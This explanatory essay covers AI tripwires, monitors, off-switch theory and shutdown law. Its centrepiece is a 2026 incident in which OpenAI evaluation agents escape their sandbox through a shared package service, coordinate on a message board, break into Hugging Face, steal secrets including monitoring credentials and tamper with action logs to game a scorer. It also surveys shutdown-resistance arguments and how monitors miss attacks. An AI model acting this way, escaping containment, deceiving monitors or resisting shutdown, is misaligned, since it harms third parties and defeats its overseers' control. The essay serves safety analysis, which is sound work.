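Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the API key stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks testers to check this set-up before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI is adding finer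 network controls to its cyber tests and will require its staff to justify any internet access.

Anthropic also wants testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open. If testers instead tell the model "You do not have internet access," an open connection makes that statement false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

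## What can a tripwire catch in a system that runs in many places?

A hole in a sandbox matters less if something stops the agent soon after it gets through. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described tripwires that test an AI, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down if it crosses a set line. The tests could cover its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking. Developers could also set bait, such as a socket that looks like an internet connection but triggers the off switch.

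Babcock and colleagues wanted checks that run all the time. If the AI broke through part of its container, or explored parts of the computer it had no reason to visit, the checks would halt it and notify the developers. To keep the AI from studying or disabling the checks, they suggested putting them in the container's outer layers, where an AI that has just broken through the first layer can't easily find them.

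It is obvious what halting an AI means when it runs on a single machine. When thousands of copies serve millions of people, someone has to decide whether an alarm should stop one conversation, one kind of task or every copy.

### Three kinds in use

Network alarms watch for unusual connections and logins. AISI describes a cyber test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert before it did any damage. Decoy data, such as a fake password, works like Bostrom's bait. Legitimate programs have no reason to use it, so a single attempt is strong evidence that something is wrong. A company can easily plant the same decoy in thousands of sandboxes.

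Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that the monitor for an AI agent is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should detect. Written reasoning is the closest thing developers have to Bostrom's check on an AI's thoughts, though a model may leave things out of it. Some monitors block an action before it happens, while others read the records afterwards and can only raise an alarm.

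A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. It resembles Bostrom's test of abilities, except that crossing it leads to a decision by the company instead of an automatic shutdown.

In the table, "yes" means that the tripwire is hard to use without the assumption.

| Tripwire | One place | One copy | Few and known channels | One operator | Containment before use |
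|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alarms and decoys | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Monitors | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Capability thresholds | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

Alarms and monitors can cover any number of copies, but only on the channels where someone has installed them. All three kinds need an operator who sees the warning and can act on it, a condition that was not met inside one company in the summer of 2026.

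### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent's code in a separate container, usually without direct internet access. Agents need software packages for programming work, so the containers shared one package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory had internet access so it could fetch packages, and many agents logged in to it with the same credentials.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They were now using the service as a message board, and they didn't have to break any of the software's rules to do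 so because they all had permission to write there.

By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting some forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who later had to respond did not learn how significant this was.

In June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that protect its public products, as is usual in such tests. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into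 the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account and tools for running commands. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and removed the shared credentials from new work. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

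Agents reached the internet again within a day by another route through the rebuilt package service. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, and that agent then got out through the package service too. The barrier between each container and the internet had failed at this service, the one component that every container could use.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. The next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to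 work with other agents, drove most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI, as a customer, asked it the next day whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not detect further suspicious activity until 19 July, when its security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service's accounts. By then agents were breaking further into OpenAI's research systems. Within three hours of the alert, they had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found that the stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

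Stopping everything took much longer than cutting the power to a single machine would have. Responders blocked ExploitGym throughout the company, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

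### Warnings that stopped nothing

The alarm of 27 June went off two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff correctly identified its cause. Babcock and colleagues' design would have halted the run automatically, but OpenAI's alarm left the decision to people. OpenAI does not explain the staff's advice, but signs of hacking are easy to dismiss in a test of how well agents can hack.

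The assumption of one operator usually fails when several companies share a system. Here it failed within one company. A team had seen the message board in May, but a different part of the company had the authority to resume testing, and the team did not affect its decision to do so in July.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had improved the monitors for this review knowing what had happened, and an earlier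 alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Around 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. These are estimates because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material.

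OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had quickly worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents broke into another company partly to get around a tripwire that did not exist, which they had pictured in detail from the paper. Babcock and colleagues wanted to hide the details of tripwires from an AI to prevent this kind of planning.

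Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents also tampered with the record of their actions, so that a command appeared to return something it had not. The cases they saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at human reviewers, but they could not rule out cases that were harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may be describing different records. A monitor that reads only a list of commands and results can be misled if the list is false. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems that record them as critical security equipment. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July supports this advice.

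OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators examined, and the terms of the investigation excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its response. The investigators' report is still strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, but the history of the alerts depends on OpenAI's own account.

### From an alarm to a stop

OpenAI's planned changes bring its alarms closer to the tripwires of 2016. It is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", and more sensors on its machines. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default after a severe alert, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

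OpenAI is also building a way to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and another to end a run if nobody answers the alert. It aims eventually to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

In a later case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to the company's incident notice, to which Rein links. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so detection took about a tenth of the total time. On 19 July, agents had needed only about ten minutes longer than those two and a half hours to get from the first alert to the stored secrets.

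AISI responded more cautiously to its own incident that summer. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and did not resume most of its testing until about the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring. OpenAI had resumed cyber testing two days after it discovered the compromise of its package service. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was more cautious and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

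### Was it an ordinary security failure?

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that most security engineers would recognise what went wrong. OpenAI put supposedly isolated agents in contact with a shared service that had internet access. Many of the agents used the same credentials, so the service had no way to distinguish one run from another. Browser makers have assumed for years that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they prepare further barriers. Horatau thinks OpenAI failed to do this. OpenAI's clean-up after the first intrusion also left behind material that let other agents regain administrator control on 19 July.

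Horatau is right about the design. A package store with no route to the internet would have blocked the way out the agents used in both May and July, and most of OpenAI's repairs follow from the same diagnosis. Ordinary security practice also includes stopping an intrusion once an alarm detects it.

But the models' behaviour also affected the outcome. Some agents found the message board but refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, attacks on infrastructure were over 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Architecture alone can't explain that drop. Anthropic also blames its own incidents partly on models that reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

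The disagreement matters most for products that need internet access, because the operator can't cut it off. If Horatau is right, better barriers between components should be enough even for these products. That view would gain support if stronger models ran for a few years in well-separated systems without escaping. Repeated escapes from systems that competent outsiders had inspected and approved would count against it.

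### Nine real alarms among 100,000

False alarms are a minor nuisance when a tripwire guards one experiment, but a serious obstacle at the scale of a public product. Suppose a provider handles a billion sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that detects 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones would catch about 9 dangerous sessions a day and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

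real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 999,999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, the provider would need over 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Those reviewers would almost never see a real case, and people quickly stop paying attention to requests that are nearly always harmless, as Claude Code's users have shown.

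The same monitor would work very well in a laboratory. AISI's cyber test had 122 runs, 10 of which included unauthorised actions. With the same error rates, the monitor would catch nine of those 10 and raise about one false alarm in every 90 such tests. Its usefulness depends as much on how common dangerous behaviour is as on its accuracy, so a good result in a test where agents often misbehave is weak evidence of how well it would perform in public use.

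One remedy is to have a second monitor check the first one's alarms. If it also detected 90% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the false ones, about eight real alarms would remain among 1,000 false ones. About 11 people could check them all. The calculation assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models trained on similar text.

A provider could also end all 100,000 flagged sessions without waiting for a person, which would annoy one customer in 10,000 and stop nine of the 10 dangerous sessions. It could not stop the whole system at each alarm, as a tripwire on a single machine would, because false alarms would arrive more than once a second.

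Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of 481 million transcripts for incidents like those at Irregular. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and picked out the four known incidents, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The search was practical because a model did the second reading and nobody was waiting for the result. An alarm meant to stop an attack has to do the same sorting within minutes.

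### What monitors miss

Few companies publish detection rates for the monitors they use. Anthropic reports that the model that checks Claude Code's commands catches about 83% of overeager actions, so roughly one in six gets through.

A long attack gives a monitor more chances. If an agent needed three overeager actions and the monitor judged each one independently, it would miss all three only about 0.5% of the time:

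0.17³ ≈ 0.005

The intrusion at Hugging Face took far more than three steps. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An attacker that fails so often is easy to notice if anyone is watching. But the calculation overstates the chance of catching quieter attacks, because a monitor that misjudges one harmless-looking step will probably misjudge the next for the same reason.

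In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring of its own models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Other researchers can't check the examples, so it is hard for them to settle the doubt.

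Monitors may also become less effective over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and some later training can give them more control over what they write. These are indirect measures, and a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so. But OpenAI's hindsight test succeeded because the agents' reasoning was so explicit. A future monitor may not have that advantage, though network alarms and decoys don't depend on explicit reasoning.

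### When a whole model crosses a line

Capability thresholds avoid the problem of a billion sessions, because a company applies them to a model rather than to each use of it. All copies have the same weights, so one test result should apply to every copy in every data centre. OpenAI's new monitoring rule works this way. A model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol needs monitoring whenever OpenAI trains or tests it with tools, and the rule covers every use of the stronger Astra models with tools inside the company's research systems.

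It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so reviewers can disagree about it in a way they could not about a wire across a doorway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research.

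The company that sets a threshold can also move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. A company may have good reason to revise a definition that proved vague or easy to misread. But it also has a commercial interest in the result, so outside reviewers need to see the old definition, the new one and the test results together.

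In the Hugging Face incident, agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a test with a short limit could have missed the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. A company that tests one copy at a time may therefore choose safeguards that are too weak for 1,200 copies working together.

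## What do theories of the off switch assume?

An alarm is only useful if people can then stop the system. Turing's remark about turning off the power assumed that the machines would let them. Since 2008, researchers have used simple models to study when a capable machine would let people turn it off. These models cover the machine's incentives in detail but mostly leave out how an order to stop would reach it.

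### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the standard argument that an AI would resist being switched off in a 2008 paper. Its abstract, which he posted as *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), describes "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a robot whose goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but it can't play chess while it is off, so staying on serves its goal better than letting someone unplug it. Omohundro expected the robot to resist being unplugged, break into other machines and copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the logic to friends, yet very smart people still argued against it.

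The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is one of those who think the argument needs more support. A system may have several goals, which may include respecting people's wishes. Staying on would then help with some goals and conflict with others, so nobody can predict whether the system would resist shutdown without knowing how it weighs them. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the foul thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to finish its task and still stop on request. Omohundro's wording allows for this, since he described tendencies that designers could counteract, though how to counteract them is a harder question.

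### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite default incentives to resist. They studied shutdown as the simplest kind of correction, and set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
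3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its normal work.

It is hard to design a machine that shuts down when its button is pressed but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Suppose the machine gets 10 points for its normal work. If it gets 5 points for shutting down after a press, it scores higher by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 15, it scores higher by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

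One remedy is to adjust the points so that the machine expects the same total whether or not it is switched off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with the example of a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The example involves one machine, one switch and one human.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in a version of this remedy. One is that an indifferent machine has no reason to put any effort into making shutdown work. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. This violates the fourth requirement, which matters most when there is more than one system to stop.

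The machine also plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss decides whether its work is worth 10 points or nothing, an average of 5. The machine could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the machine values this plan at 10 and arranges its own shutdown on tails. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements.

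*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) reverses the third requirement by making shutdown the machine's goal. A machine that could reach its own shutdown button would press it, and one that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone. The paper concedes that such a machine might manipulate people into switching it off, but argues that this problem is not so serious. However, if each copy of the machine seeks only its own shutdown, the other copies keep running when one shuts down.

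### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, started from a machine that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The machine is considering one act, which is worth some amount U to the human. U is positive if the act helps and negative if it does harm. The human knows U, while the machine knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

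- **Act at once**, bypassing the switch. The expected value is E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Announce the act and wait.** The human permits it if U is positive and otherwise switches the machine off. The result is whichever is larger, U or 0, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

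E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

So waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the act could turn out either way. For example, suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 6 because the human has information about U that the machine lacks. If the human presses the switch, that is evidence that the act was a bad idea, so the machine has no reason to resist. This would not be true of a random power cut, which gives no information about U.

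The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the act is good. If the probability of a good result rises to 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9, so waiting gains 2 points instead of 6. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting.

### A human who makes mistakes

The small advantage of waiting disappears if the human is unreliable. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice one time in five, and the machine is 90% sure that the act is good:

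wait: 0.9 × 10 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−20) × 0.2 = 6.8

Acting at once is still worth 7, so the machine would bypass the switch. With the original probabilities, waiting for the same human is worth 3.2, which is still better than acting at once or switching off. A machine that is certain the act is good would bypass the switch if there were any risk of the human pressing it by mistake.

This is not always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly judged its operators to be as unreliable as toddlers would deny them the switch for the same reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine holds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar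 conclusion from a different model: if the human is fallible, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

Real supervisors can have worse faults than occasional error, as the habits of Claude Code's users suggest. If a human approved 93% of requests at random, waiting for approval would be worth only 93% of E[U]. The machine would then do better to act without asking whenever it expected the act to help, because the human's answer would give it no information about whether the act was a good one.

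Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many possible actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve this by making it unsure of everything. They also assumed that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. A machine with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

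Soares and colleagues had already objected that a machine may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose designers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure only about how to do so. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine's goal is whatever the human really values. Designers would have to build in that goal correctly, and the game does not include a method for doing so.

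### A human who sees less

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that a machine may bypass its switch even when the human never makes a mistake and both want the same result. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

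| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the operating system alone. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is therefore (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

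The best plan is for the assistant to run the old code without asking, which bypasses the switch half the time, and to ask only about the new code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is new, so they agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always wait without getting a worse result if the human knows everything it knows. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the machine wait less often. In another version of the example, the assistant always waits when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one kind of code without asking when the person knows the full number. An agent that has just read thousands of files usually knows much that its user does not, so this problem is likely to be common.

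### What interruptions teach

All these machines already understand their situation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a machine that is still being trained by reinforcement learning. Stopping it affects the rewards it earns and therefore what it learns.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. On average, going outside now earns 0.5:

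0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Other machines might learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong call a machine "safely interruptible" if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the machine follows a substitute rule, such as standing still. Whether this distorts learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate how much reward each action will lead to, but they count the next step differently:

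Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but half the time the button forces the machine to take one worth 0. Q-learning still counts the next step as 10 every time, because it uses the value of the best action available even if the machine was not allowed to take it. Sarsa counts the step as 5 on average, so a machine using Sarsa learns to avoid places where people press the button. Designers can fix this by having Sarsa count the action the machine would have chosen without the interruption.

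The proof requires the machine to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button cannot always work during early learning. The chance that a press takes effect has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets this chance at 1 − 1/log(t) at step t, so about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. Designers could choose a schedule with fewer failures, but even rare deliberate failures would be undesirable in an emergency stop.

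Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether all learning algorithms can be made safe in this way. They were unsure, for example, about policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly. Many of the reinforcement learning methods that developers now use on language models are forms of policy search.

### More than one machine

These results do not automatically carry over to several machines. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from using a switch that still works. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safe for a single machine. The paper's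 remedy is to let the machines detect interruptions and leave those experiences out of their learning.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two machines and one human. Both machines wait for the human only under certain combinations of beliefs about the human's wishes and reliability. In some cases, a machine becomes more inclined to wait as the human becomes less reliable, which a designer would probably not expect.

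Even these versions have only a few machines, each within reach of a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that one of their two players could stand for the whole human race and the other for all AI systems. The mathematics still works under this reading, but all AI systems then count as a single player that one press of the switch can stop.

Theories of the off switch need fewer of the five assumptions than proposals for a sealed box do. The machine may have any number of channels to the outside world, because its restraint comes from its goals or training. Designers have to build in that restraint before they rely on it. The basic models also assume that there is one copy of the machine and one operator, and that the switch works wherever the machine is. El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", a claim that is reasonable for a robot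 in a warehouse.

### Willingness and reach

Stopping a system that runs in many places depends on willingness and reach. A copy is willing if it accepts an order to stop and leaves the means of stopping it intact. People have reach if they can get the order, or a power cut, to every copy.

Training can put a willingness to be shut down into a model's weights, which all its copies share. But copies also have different instructions, conversations and stored memories, so they won't always behave alike. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models usually obey requests to stop, but that compliance varies with the model and the setting.

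A copy of an AI cannot inherit reach, meaning whether a shutdown order can get to it and be carried out. Reach depends on who runs the machine, whether they receive the order, and whether they have the authority and the means to act on it. Even a copy fully willing to shut down keeps running if nobody tells it to stop. When OpenAI shut down its research models after the Hugging Face intrusion, it missed one version at first.

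Small gaps in reach add up quickly. If people stop each copy with probability 0.99, and the copies are independent, the chance of stopping all 1,000 is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

| Copies | Chance that all stop | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, people could afford to miss each copy only about once in 100,000 attempts.

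The weak point of this calculation is that it treats each copy's shutdown as independent. A provider that controls all its servers can send them one command, which may work everywhere or fail everywhere, so the chance of stopping all the copies could be close to 99%. The copies' willingness to shut down can also fail everywhere at once, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. The calculation fits better when many separate owners each have to act.

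Repeated attempts help if failures are due to chance. A second independent attempt on the copies still running would raise the chance of stopping all 1,000 to about 90%, and a third to 99.9%. More attempts do not help with a copy nobody can find, or one whose owner refuses to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore treats an off switch as a matter of infrastructure and institutions. It asks who should control the switch, and how far AI models could spread before a switch became infeasible.

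How much a surviving copy matters depends on what it can do. A copy that only answers a customer's questions may do no harm. One that can access the weights file and rent servers could start others, which would undo the shutdown. A system's willingness to be shut down therefore matters even when people can cut the power, because an unwilling system may copy itself somewhere they can't reach, as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues comes closest to covering this. It allows a machine to create only successors that also obey shutdown commands, but those successors would still have to receive the command.

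## What can a legal order to shut down an AI system reach?

A government can make a shutdown order reach further by requiring companies to build in ways to stop a model, and it can fine those that refuse. Lawmakers then have to specify what must stop and who must stop it, and small changes in wording affect which copies keep running.

### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes two shutdown duties. Before training a model, a developer would have to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" unless it could rule out dangerous abilities in advance. Operators of large computing clusters would need a similar ability for emergencies.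 The state could also ask a court to order a shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights, but only after harm had occurred or when the public faced an imminent threat.

The definition of a full shutdown changed several times. In the bill, "derivative" covered both unaltered copies and modified versions.

| Draft | What had to stop |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The model and all copies and derivatives, on every computer or storage device that "a person" controlled |
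| Early June | The same, but only on computers controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator, and with an exemption for copies under a standard public licence |
| Mid-June | Training, the model, and derivatives that the developer controlled |
| August, as passed | Training, plus the model and derivatives that the developer controlled |

Open-weight developers objected because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If the first definition included those copies, nobody could publish a model's weights and still comply. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into the models themselves and might be liable for uses they could not control. It found the early June exemption hard to interpret and too weak.

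The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which explains the mid-June changes to the bill, states that developers could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch.

The Assembly committee also found a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most of the bill's duties, and an unaltered copy counted as a derivative, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and run the copy without meeting those duties. The drafters had treated the original as the one machine to regulate, although every copy of the weights can do the same things. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both the original and unaltered copies.

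As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". It addressed the objection from open-weight developers by narrowing the requirement, so that they could comply by stopping their own servers while every downloaded copy kept running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. Amendments to a later California bill required much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as requiring developers only to disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control.

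Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. His order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026), but it did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

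### Nineteen days without two models

By then the federal government had already taken two leading models out of service without a kill-switch law. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), to citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

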